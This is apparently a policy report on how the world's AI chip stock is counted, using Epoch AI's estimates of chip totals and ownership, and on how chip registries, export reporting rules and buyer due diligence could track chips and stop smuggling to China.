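Google historically kept all its TPUs, so it had no chip sales to report. But it pays Broadcom to have them made, and Broadcom reports its revenue to investors. In its 2024 financial year, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors and indicated that 65–70% of this came from custom processors, or about $8–8.5 billion. The other main customer was Meta, whose spending of about $987 million is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that spending leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion for Google. A similar calculation for 2025 gives about $12 billion.

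The next step is to estimate what Google pays for each chip. You and colleagues add up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allow for Broadcom's profit:

*price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's margin)*

The seller's margin is estimated at about 60%, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 65%. A TPU v6e costs around $1,750 to make, so Google would pay $3,500 at the lowest margin and $5,000 at the highest. The same sum would therefore buy over 40% more chips at the lowest margin than at the highest.

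An estimate can be close to the true number of chips but far from their true computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its view of how quickly Google had moved to newer TPUs. The estimated number of chips rose by about 5% and estimated spending by 3%, but the estimate of the chips' combined computing power rose by 36%.

Epoch AI had no suitable revenue figure for Amazon's Trainium2, so it started with two data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi. It estimated from satellite images and Amazon's statements that they held 1.3 million chips. It judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s in existence, which gave a total of 2.5 million and a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

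That turned out to be much too high. In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, well below the bottom of its earlier range. If its count of the chips at the two sites was right, those sites held more than 90% of the total. Morgan Stanley had come much closer by starting from production. In early 2025 it forecast that Amazon would make 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2s that year, based on the share of TSMC's packaging it expected Amazon to get. Epoch AI had looked at this forecast and thought it was too low.

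Epoch AI bases its Huawei estimate on other analysts' work, because neither Huawei's accounts nor its factories offer a good starting point. It follows SemiAnalysis fairly closely, because those estimates are the most detailed, and arrives at 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000–620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips, if right, would amount to only about 150,000 H100e even if all were Huawei's stronger model. Epoch AI has since added another Chinese designer, Cambricon, whose annual report states how many units it made and sold.

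### The world's stock and how fast it is growing

Epoch AI released its first total on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100e and calculated that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of 2025 at about 20 million, the figure given earlier. Part of the increase comes from the extra months covered, because the latest Nvidia accounts available that January ended in October. Some of the rest comes from the upward revision for TPUs.

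These totals count chips sold in recent years, including any that have since failed or been retired. Epoch AI expects this to make little difference while sales are growing so fast. The records go back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. They leave out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

Estimates of growth have come down. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's January finding of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, in a finding dated 29 October 2026, that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The older figure included 2023, when the H100 arrived and quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Over three years, the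 older rate would produce a 36-fold increase and the newer one about 16-fold.

Even at the slower rate, any total is soon out of date. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is a tenth of the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, while their computing power doubled because Google's newer chips are much faster.

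Public accounts also lag behind shipments. When Epoch AI published its October finding, Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but Nvidia's latest accounts ended in July and included no Rubin sales.

Customs records show roughly where chips go, which company accounts mostly don't. Using these records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI calculates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

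### From the total to each owner

Epoch AI divides Nvidia's chips among their owners by starting with Nvidia's statement, repeated in most quarters, that large cloud companies provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia's wording varies, but the group usually seems to include Oracle and not Meta. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia gave a figure of just over 50% that included both. Epoch AI also has to assume that Nvidia counts chips these companies buy through server makers, which is reasonable because the figure would otherwise badly understate how much Nvidia depends on them.

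Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each company buys from Nvidia. Epoch AI combines their figures and compares them with the companies' capital spending. Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. The same share in 2025 would have meant that Nvidia received a smaller proportion of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It estimates 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

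These are shares of spending, and the largest customers probably pay less per chip. SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5–10% on servers. With a 10% discount, a company gets about 11% more chips than it would at full price. But the big buyers make up half the market and pull the average price down, so they get only about 6% more chips than they would at the average price. With a 5% discount, they get 3% more. Epoch AI adjusts its chip counts for these buyers accordingly.

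The uncertainty grows at each step. Suppose the total for Nvidia could be wrong by 15% in either direction, and Oracle's share is 7.5%, give or take two percentage points. If both errors go the same way, Oracle's true holding could be almost 40% below the estimate or more than 45% above it. The same error in share matters more for smaller holders, since one percentage point changes Microsoft's holding by about 5% and Oracle's by 13%. Mistakes in dividing chips among companies don't affect the world total, because any chips wrongly credited to Amazon are missing from another company's count.

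Comparisons between companies can be more reliable than the estimated range for each company's chip holdings suggests. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, most of its customers own more too, and their ranking may not change. Epoch AI therefore warns that two overlapping ranges don't prove that either company could be ahead.

The estimate that Google owns 5 million H100e depends mostly on the Broadcom calculation. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs make up almost 4 million of that total, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The calculation assumes Google owns every TPU, which was reasonable through 2025. But Broadcom planned to sell TPUs directly to Anthropic and others from 2026, so its revenue will no longer show how many Google owns unless someone can separate its TPU sales by customer.

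The most precise figure is for CoreWeave, because the company disclosed so much. CoreWeave told investors that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. From the GPUs and capacity added that year, Epoch AI calculated that each new GPU needed 1,472 watts, including the equipment around it. It then used CoreWeave's reported power, with higher wattages for newer chips, to estimate the GPUs added in 2025. It estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of that year, with an uncertainty interval of about 3% either way. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's revenue was $5.1 billion.

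Epoch AI subtracts the chips held by large American owners and known Chinese purchases, then puts the remainder, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, under "Other". This category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects that foreign governments support, and businesses that buy their own machines. Mistakes made elsewhere in the count also affect it. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once for Oracle and once under "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%.

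Such errors matter for the most quoted ownership figure, the five American hyperscalers' share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's newsletter had put it at about two-thirds. Epoch AI now puts it at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Removing a million H100e that did not exist would explain roughly the difference between the newsletter's estimate and the current one. The hyperscalers' lead is far too large for an error of this size to put it in doubt, but a million H100e is more than CoreWeave's entire fleet.

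### What sellers' order books would show

Public accounts are good enough to identify the largest chip owners and follow the market over several quarters. They could also reveal that a hyperscaler had declared only half of its chips, but probably not that it had left out 5%.

Factory output and company accounts can't be used to find a single purchase of a few thousand chips. The 3,200 H100s that could train a model to 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would cost about $80 million at $25,000 each. That is about 0.2% of Nvidia's average quarterly computing revenue of $37 billion in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year. Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells by October 2025, and one percent of that total is 70,000 chips, about 22 times as many as the buyer needs.

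A regulator with Nvidia's order book could see how many chips of each model a customer had ordered, at what price and for what date. It would not have to estimate price, product mix or discounts, which are the main sources of error in Epoch AI's Nvidia estimates. It would also see demand earlier, because an order can precede delivery by months, while Nvidia records revenue only on delivery and investors learn of it weeks after the quarter ends. Broadcom's order book would show which TPUs were for Google and which were for Anthropic.

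However, Nvidia's direct customer is often a server maker. A 2023 estimate attributed only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to servers it had assembled itself. Nvidia's order book might therefore list 50,000 GPUs sold to Supermicro, but not the 3,200 that a start-up later bought from Supermicro. Nvidia must have some information about final customers, because it tells investors what share of its sales goes to hyperscalers. But Epoch AI thinks those statements are partly estimates of where chips will end up, and they concern the buyers that are easiest to identify.

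To find the start-up, the regulator would also need the order books of the server makers and any distributors in between. It would have to match the entries across those books, because the same GPU would appear once when Nvidia sold it to Supermicro and again when Supermicro sold a server containing it. Otherwise the regulator would count the GPU twice, which is the mistake Epoch AI made with Oracle. Serial numbers would solve this if every seller recorded them.

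Even if the order books were complete and matched, they would be accurate only up to the last sale by a company that has to report. If a start-up closes after a year and sells its servers to a company abroad, the regulator's records will still list the start-up as the owner.

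## Recording who buys each chip: registries, notification rules and retail sales

A seller's order book lists only the seller's own customers. A chip registry would also cover resales, so a start-up that sold its servers would have to report the sale, and so would a company abroad that sold them again. A government could build a registry from notification requirements, which oblige owners to tell an authority about a transfer but not to get its permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

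### A chip's record from factory to scrap

The manufacturer would make the first entry by giving each chip a unique identifier. Chips already have serial numbers, but someone could remove or copy a printed one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a cryptographic identifier, built into the hardware or tied to the chip's firmware (its built-in software). Another option is to identify each chip by its tiny manufacturing irregularities, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this needs more research. A registry could start with serial numbers and move to stronger identifiers later. Registering chips at the factory would also include those that are never sold, such as the TPUs Google keeps for itself.

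Each time a chip changed hands, the seller would report the new owner. Ideally the buyer would confirm the report, because otherwise the seller could name someone who knew nothing about the sale.

Owners would also have to report chips they lost, destroyed or scrapped. Because some chips do fail, an owner could secretly pass on working chips and report them as failures. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that around 5% of Nvidia's A100s fail each year under heavy use. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips could report 5,000 failures a year without raising suspicion, even if many of those chips still worked. Shavit would have the authorities investigate any owner who lost a large number of chips. The authorities would probably also need to inspect the chips reported as failed.

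Finally, someone has to compare the records with actual chips. Inspectors could not look at all of them, but a random sample can show whether many are missing. Suppose the registry lists *S* chips and *N* of them have gone. A chip picked at random is still there with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, and *n* such checks all find nothing wrong with probability (1 − *N*/*S*)^*n*. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors therefore need

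*n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)*

In CNAS's example, 10,000 of 1 million exported chips are missing. Inspectors would need to make 229 checks to have a 90% chance of noticing that any are missing, or about 460 a year if they repeated the exercise every six months. BIS made about 1,000 checks on exported goods of all kinds in 2021.

The stock is larger now. If a quarter of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count are outside the United States, that is about 5 million. Inspectors would need to make about 3,600 checks every six months to notice that 3,200 of those were missing. CNAS estimates that each check would cost $200 and that fixed costs, mostly for staff in about 30 offices around the world, would be $10.8 million a year. The programme would therefore cost a little over $12 million a year.

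Mistakes in the records would be a bigger problem than the cost. On average, those 3,600 checks would find only two or three of the missing chips. If one entry in a hundred were wrong for an innocent reason, such as a server having moved to another building, they would also produce 36 false alarms, each of which inspectors would have to follow up.

CNAS suggests that owners could post the selected chips to a nearby US government office, with too little notice to bring a chip back from China first. Data centres routinely replace broken chips, and CNAS calculates that inspections would cause 10 to 100 times fewer swaps than failures do. But posting a chip is harder with Nvidia's GB200 systems, which put 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack.

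### Who would keep the records

Under Shavit's plan, the international consortium that monitors the factories would also keep the directory of chip owners, because governments that don't trust each other would have to rely on the same list. Sastry and colleagues don't specify who would run the international registry they suggest.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to pause the training of very large models worldwide. They too would set up an international body, with a database listing each chip's serial number, past and present owners, place of use and declared purpose. Certified auditors would compare the entries with data centres' logs. The body might have no power over governments, so it would rely on national customs officers to seize unregistered chips and on suppliers to refuse firmware updates to anyone breaking the rules.

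One model for this body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which accounts for nuclear material from production through storage to use. Its inspectors compare what a country declares with what they find, and in the 1990s this exposed discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. North Korea still announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors can also sometimes detect traces of nuclear material in the environment, even at undeclared sites, but a chip in a warehouse leaves no such traces. The other model is Intelsat, which Al Ramiah and colleagues describe as tracking who owns satellites around the world. They point out that chips pose problems that satellites don't, because companies make millions of chips a year, and chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses.

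Under CNAS's less ambitious 2023 plan, BIS would keep the registry, which would cover only exported chips subject to US controls. One agency could start much sooner than a consortium, but other governments would have to trust its account of the records. That is acceptable for enforcing US export rules, but it would hardly be acceptable for a treaty that includes China.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't design a registry of their own. They argue that tracking new chips should keep working even if a dangerous training run needs fewer and fewer of them, because the system follows each chip individually. In their comparison of eight treaty proposals, the only one without a registry of chip locations is the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. This seems too strict, given that its database would record where each chip is used. (Koopmanschap is an author of both papers.)

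### A leaner rule for exports

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote CNAS's 2023 plan, proposed a simpler measure in June 2025. CNAS published the proposal with draft text for the US export regulations, based on an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras. Grunewald and Fist believe BIS could introduce the measure without new powers or a bigger budget.

The rule would apply when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location within any three-month period and a foreign place or company was involved. The previous owner would send BIS the purchase order, if there was one, and a spreadsheet with these details for each item:

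- the serial number, or more exactly the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can read on the device
- the product name and its export classification number
- whether the owner has declared it lost
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner
- the name, address and telephone number of whoever owns or runs the place where it will be
- the dates on which the transfer should begin and end

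Moving a chip between two buildings of the same company counts as a change of location, and a gift or a sale to an affiliated company counts as a change of owner. Loans and leases do not count as changes of owner, so the records would not show who was renting a chip.

Grunewald and Fist describe the deadline as a month, but the draft allows until the end of the month after the transfer. A company that sold chips on 1 March could wait until 30 April to report it. Smuggled chips took only weeks to arrive in China in 2024, so BIS would usually hear too late to stop a shipment. The records would be more useful for tracing chips after they had been smuggled. If investigators found a smuggled server, they could use its serial number to look up who last reported owning it and who that owner claimed to have sold it to.

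The draft rule doesn't require buyers to confirm a purchase or sellers to name the buyer's parent company. It also doesn't cover sales between two American companies, so a smuggler could set up a company in the United States, buy chips there without anyone having to report the sale, and ship them abroad without telling BIS.

The meaning of "100 items" is also unclear. The draft applies to export category 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips. If a server with eight GPUs is one item, a company could send 800 GPUs abroad in three months without reporting them. BIS could avoid this by counting chips instead of items.

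The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not adopted this proposal or any other general duty to report transfers of AI chips. The closest it has come is its November 2026 rule, which exempts US-headquartered buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand from the new licence requirement only if the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must make the report. BIS should therefore learn of most legal sales of such chips in these five countries, through either a licence application or a report, but not in most of Europe, where neither is required.

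Two earlier rules have less in common with CNAS's draft. The trade-law bulletin *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in October 2023, effective from 17 November, requiring notice of exports of certain chips just below its performance limit. The notices help BIS monitor these weaker chips but do not track the strongest ones through resale. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amended the part of the regulations where CNAS's text would go, but mainly concerns whom chip factories may be working for.

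### Adding up small purchases

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. Someone could buy these in 32 batches of 100 without any batch reaching the reporting threshold in CNAS's draft, which is 101 chips. The table shows how many sellers the buyer would need if each sold as many chips as it could without having to report the sale.

| Largest unreported sale to one buyer in three months | Sellers needed to supply 3,200 chips in three months | Sellers needed over a year |
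|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | 400 | 100 |
| 100 chips | 32 | 8 |
| 1,000 chips | 4 | 1 |

The first row uses a limit from CNAS's 2023 plan, which would exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market. A buyer could find eight sellers without much difficulty, but dealing with 100 would take a lot of work, and any of them might become suspicious.

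The table assumes that a company counts its sales to each customer separately, but the draft doesn't say whether it should. Suppose a distributor sells 40 GPUs to each of ten foreign customers. If the rule applies to the total of 400, the distributor has to report all ten sales, and only very small distributors could supply chips without reporting them. If the rule applies to each customer separately, the distributor reports nothing. BIS would learn about far more sales if the rule used the total.

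Even then, a distributor cannot know what its customer has bought elsewhere, so only the authority that receives the reports can add up the customer's purchases. It has to count them by ultimate owner and over more than three months. Otherwise, one person could set up 32 companies with 100 chips each. US law already has a similar rule for cash, under which a business that receives more than $10,000 must report it even if the money comes in several related payments. CNAS points out that an existing export rule forbids splitting orders to stay under a limit, but smugglers could ignore it.

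Two thresholds would therefore make sense. Sellers could report every sale of more than eight chips, and the authority could look more closely at any owner whose total reached, say, 1,000. With a single threshold of 1,000, the authority would never receive reports of the smaller sales it needed to add up.

Small deals seem to be common in the illegal trade. CNAS estimates from news reports that the average vendor of banned GPUs in China sold about 200 a year, or 50 every three months, although reporters also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800. If vendors bought in similar quantities, a reporting threshold of 100 would have missed many of the sales that supplied them.

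### Graphics cards sold in shops

Anyone can buy a gaming graphics card in a shop. Nvidia's top models are the closest to data-centre chips. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's peak 16-bit speed in the mode normally used for training, and the RTX 5090, released in 2025, has a little over a fifth. Going by peak speed alone, about 19,000 RTX 4090s or 15,000 RTX 5090s would match 3,200 H100s.

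At their launch price of $1,600, the 19,000 RTX 4090s would cost about $30 million, compared with roughly $80 million for the H100s. But each 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, against the H100's 80, and exchanges data at less than a tenth of the speed. Shavit leaves gaming cards out of the monitoring system partly because the largest training runs would be much less efficient on them. If slow communication halved their utilisation, a developer would need 38,000 of them, which would draw about 17 megawatts before cooling, while the H100s would draw just over 2.

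This obstacle is shrinking. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from DeepMind on training models with about a hundredth of the communication capacity previously needed between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and moving data more efficiently doesn't lower the cost of electricity.

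Companies sell about 35 million desktop graphics cards a year. Nvidia doesn't publish how many of these are its top model, but if one in twenty were, that would be 1.75 million cards, and the 19,000 needed to match the H100s would be about four days' sales. But a full year's sales would be equivalent to only about 290,000 H100s, or 2% of the AI computing power that companies added in 2025, and most of the cards would be in people's homes.

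A registry of this model alone would gain 1.75 million entries a year, nearly all for gamers. It would soon be out of date, because people resell cards to strangers online. Shavit calls policing how people use their own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

A far less intrusive rule would require shops and wholesalers to report any customer who bought more than 100 top-end cards in three months. The reports would cover a developer who ordered 19,000 cards from one supplier, but hardly any gamers. They would also cover animation studios, cryptocurrency miners and universities, so someone would have to ask these buyers what the cards were for. A patient buyer could still avoid being reported by making 190 purchases of 100 cards, or by paying people to buy a few each.

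Tracking every card would reveal this last trick only if the buyers reported handing the cards over, and they would have been paid not to. A complete registry would therefore find few buyers that bulk reports missed. The most useful reports would come from wholesalers, because the easiest way to get 19,000 cards is to buy them by the pallet. Large orders are normal for wholesalers, so they would need to report whether the buyer was a retailer.

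Most proposals do not address gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of whether these cards could be used to break a treaty to later research. BIS's October 2023 rule made an exception for consumer chips, but Nvidia told investors that the rule covered the RTX 4090. CNAS's draft has no exception for gaming cards, so it would probably apply to a foreign shipment of more than 100 of them.

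### Objections to keeping records

Privacy is a fairly small concern for data-centre chips, because the buyers are mostly companies and a server with eight H100s costs around $200,000. Shavit would exempt individuals who own only a small fraction of the chips. The more serious worry is that a government might use the registry for other purposes, such as pressuring a university or company it disliked. Even if the law forbade this, a later government could change it.

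Companies may object more strongly to revealing their plans. A large order shows that a developer is preparing something, and a database of everyone's orders would attract spies. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of how many chips the biggest companies own and use, but not delivery dates or the serial numbers at each address, which CNAS's form would include. Under the draft, companies would email all this to BIS in spreadsheets. That would cost little, but email is a poor way to handle a list of where billions of dollars' worth of hardware is. BIS would need a secure system and strict limits on access, which its present budget might not cover. An international registry would be even more sensitive, so each government could keep its own detailed records and report to the international body, as governments do with nuclear material.

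Small distributors would have more paperwork. CNAS replies that large sellers probably track most of this information already and could automate the reports, while small ones sell few enough chips to fill in the form by hand. This seems right, since a distributor selling chips at $25,000 each would have to sell at least $2.5 million worth in three months before it had to report anything. With a threshold of eight chips, that figure would fall to $225,000, and a free online form would start to matter.

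Older chips are harder to record. Epoch AI could not trace roughly 4.5 million of them to a particular company, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 1.12 million of these are in China and 3.36 million elsewhere. CNAS's draft would gradually cover some of them, because it applies to any large foreign transfer after the starting date, whatever the age of the chips. But a company that bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 and never moved them would not be recorded unless a separate rule required it to declare the chips it already had.

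The last objection is that many sellers are outside the authority's reach. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis argued that registering chips at manufacture would be simple for the United States, because only two or three American companies would need to cooperate. Nvidia and AMD together had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Broadcom would now have to join, since it sells Google's TPUs to outside customers. Tracking chips after that would be much harder. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a deal between them to the US government. It thought this would require a drastic expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It also expected allies to object.

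CNAS disagrees that BIS would need new powers. A distributor in Malaysia that failed to report would be breaking US export regulations, and BIS could fine it, blacklist it and advise Nvidia to stop supplying it. The November 2026 rule gives this view some support, because it requires reports from companies that re-export or transfer chips abroad as well as from American exporters. But those companies report to avoid needing a licence. A general duty to report would offer them nothing in return, and allied governments might well resent it.

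Neither argument applies much to a dealer in Shenzhen who already sells banned chips and has no Nvidia contract to lose. For those chips, the registry would at best show the last company outside China that reported having them, and BIS would have to start by questioning that company.

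## Checking the buyer before the sale

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) questions the last company known to have had a smuggled chip, the chip is already in China, but a seller can ask many of the same questions before shipping anything. These checks on a buyer's identity, owners and plans are called due diligence. The fullest official list is BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which mostly gives sellers advice and warning signs ("red flags") rather than new legal duties.

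### What a seller can check

The table groups the main checks in that guidance and adds the answers that should make a seller hold an order.

| What the seller checks | What it can show | When to hold the order |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: business licence, address, website, date of incorporation | Whether the company exists, and whether it is older than the export controls | The address belongs to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company, or resembles that of a blacklisted firm |
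| Owners: headquarters of the ultimate parent company | Whether the sale needs a licence | The buyer won't name its parent, or the parent is Chinese and there is no licence |
| Stated use, compared with the buyer's actual business | Whether the buyer has a plausible need for the chips | The business has no obvious use for that many chips and the buyer can't explain the order |
| Site: installation address, power, cooling and space | Whether the chips could run where the buyer says they will | There is no installation address, or the data centre won't confirm that it can run the machines |
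| Resale: name and address of the next customer | Whether the buyer is the real user | The buyer already has a customer but won't say who it is |

A red flag means the seller should ask more questions and ship only once it has good answers. Two of BIS's flags are very broad. One applies to any customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, and the other to any customer that had received some and has bought many more since. Together they cover nearly every company that has joined the AI boom, including Microsoft, so a seller that held every flagged order would make very few sales.

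The identity check is the easiest to pass, because even a newly registered company has a real business licence. Ownership matters more, since it can decide whether a sale is legal. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's summary of BIS guidance from 31 May 2026, explains that an advanced chip needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is. This has been the rule since November 2023.

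Sellers have less reason to trace other kinds of ownership. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but then suspended it. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. For AI chips, the suspension matters mostly when the blacklisted owner is outside China, because a Chinese parent already triggers the licence requirement.

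*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), an IAPS report on the situation as of July 2026, recommends that exporters use specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. It also suggests comparing the buyer's stated use with public records of its business. Both checks could be in place within about a year. The ownership search works well before export, but it can't monitor what happens afterwards. If a buyer passes in March and a Chinese company acquires it in June, the seller's records won't show the change.

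A seller can check whether the buyer's site has enough power, which is harder to fake than paperwork. CoreWeave's figures imply that each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including power for the equipment around it, so a buyer of 3,200 H100s needs a site with nearly 5 megawatts to spare. BIS suggests that sellers get a written statement from the data centre that it has the necessary infrastructure and that the buyer is allowed to operate there, and ideally visit the site or send an independent auditor.

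BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts for such servers. That is enough for about 6,800 H100s, which could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in six weeks at 40% utilisation. A site half that size could do it in three months, so the limit is too high to find everyone who could train a model above the threshold. Even if a site has enough power to run the chips, the buyer may still send them somewhere else.

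For resales, BIS suggests that the customer promise to follow US export rules and to impose the same terms on whoever buys the chips next. An honest distributor buying for stock may not know its next customer, so the seller has to rely on that promise. This is the weakest of the checks, because a smuggler will make the same promise without intending to keep it.

### Why sellers often know so little

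Each company in the chain normally checks only its own customer. By the time a chip reaches its user, Nvidia may be four sales away and have no contract with anyone involved. CNAS therefore wants chip companies to require their distributors to make the same checks they do, and to tell BIS what they have done. It adds that AI chip companies typically lack defence companies' long experience of exporting sensitive goods.

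The law gives sellers little reason to investigate buyers further. An exporter faces criminal penalties only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that the company knew about a violation, but CNAS says the agency is reportedly reluctant to do so. A seller will therefore probably get away with not asking more questions, and by asking them it may learn something that makes a profitable sale illegal.

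US regulations try to address this by defining "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a deliberate failure to find out. BIS's guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind". But it is hard to prove that a company avoided a fact on purpose when all it did was accept a form that looked complete. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to investigate red flags properly.

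More frequent penalties would do more than larger ones to make careful checks worthwhile, because the maximum fine is already large. A civil penalty can be as much as twice the value of the transaction, or $240 million for a sale of $120 million. If the seller expected to make $12 million on that sale, even a 5% chance of the maximum fine would cancel out the profit on average. At a 1% chance, the expected fine would be only $2.4 million.

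BIS does sometimes impose large fines. Fortune (2026) reports that the chip-design software company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million after admitting that employees had transferred sensitive technology to a Chinese university. But Cadence's own staff made those transfers, and building a case against a server maker is much harder when its customer's customer lied.

All this also limits how much a seller's denial proves. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia has consistently said there is "no evidence" of AI chips being diverted. That may well be true of Nvidia's own records. But CNAS found that American chip companies often don't know where their chips end up, so a lack of evidence in their records doesn't mean that no chips were diverted.

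### An appliance company orders 2,400 H100s

Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, published in The Information in 2024, reports that an electric appliance company in eastern China wanted 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. US rules barred the sale of these chips to China. The company went to a chip broker in Malaysia rather than one of Nvidia's authorised distributors. The broker arranged for it to set up a shell company there that concealed any link to the Chinese parent.

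A developer with 2,400 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months at 40% utilisation, so this purchase was large enough to matter for frontier AI as well as export controls.

A seller dealing with the shell company would have seen a Malaysian buyer. At the time, an ordinary Malaysian company could import H100s without a US licence. Checking the shell's name against a blacklist would probably have found nothing, because the company was new. The sale needed a licence only because of the shell's Chinese parent, which the arrangement hid.

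The other checks could have raised doubts without revealing the owner. The buyer had been incorporated after October 2022 and, as a new shell, had no business history to explain a $120 million order. The servers needed about 3.5 megawatts, so the seller could have asked which data centre had agreed to house them and then called it. BIS's later 10-megawatt guideline would not have singled out a site of that size. A genuine start-up might also have no track record, but it should be able to say where its servers are going. If the buyer had no convincing answer, the seller should have held the order.

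A seller can't count on an unusual price to reveal a smuggler. The order came to $50,000 per H100, including its share of the server, when the chip alone cost about $25,000–30,000, so someone was probably making a lot of money. But if the broker kept the difference, the broker's supplier saw a normal price. CNAS also found that smuggled chips were generally not much more expensive than legal ones.

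Nvidia's authorised distributors may never have had a chance to check the shell company, because the buyer avoided them. They could have checked the broker, or whoever supplied the broker, but that would have helped only if they had insisted on knowing who the next customer was.

### Front companies in the United States

A buyer in the United States may be acting for customers abroad. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that a Tampa company called Janford Realtor bought Nvidia chips for customers in China. Authorities say Janford never took part in any real-estate transactions (Fortune, 2025). The group behind it allegedly sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

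An estate agency has no obvious use for 400 A100 data-centre GPUs. Anyone who compared Janford's name with its order should have asked for an explanation, and then for evidence that the company had ever sold property. However, a sale between two American companies needs no export licence, so nobody had to ask Janford these questions for a licence application. BIS's guidance of May 2025 explicitly applies several of its red flags to domestic customers, but by then the chips had already been shipped.

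In a larger case, federal investigators allege that the owner of a shell company in Houston bought thousands of Nvidia chips for a smuggling scheme that began in October 2024 and lasted eight months. The seller was Lenovo, one of the world's biggest computer makers, according to The Wire China. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told the publication that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but this scheme ran directly through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active, and he wondered how many others there were.

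### What BIS can check itself

BIS has limited ability to do the checks that sellers skip. CNAS reported in June 2025 that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. As of May 2024, it reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit its investigations inside China. Its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms over several years, while its workload had grown enormously after Russia invaded Ukraine and the chip controls began.

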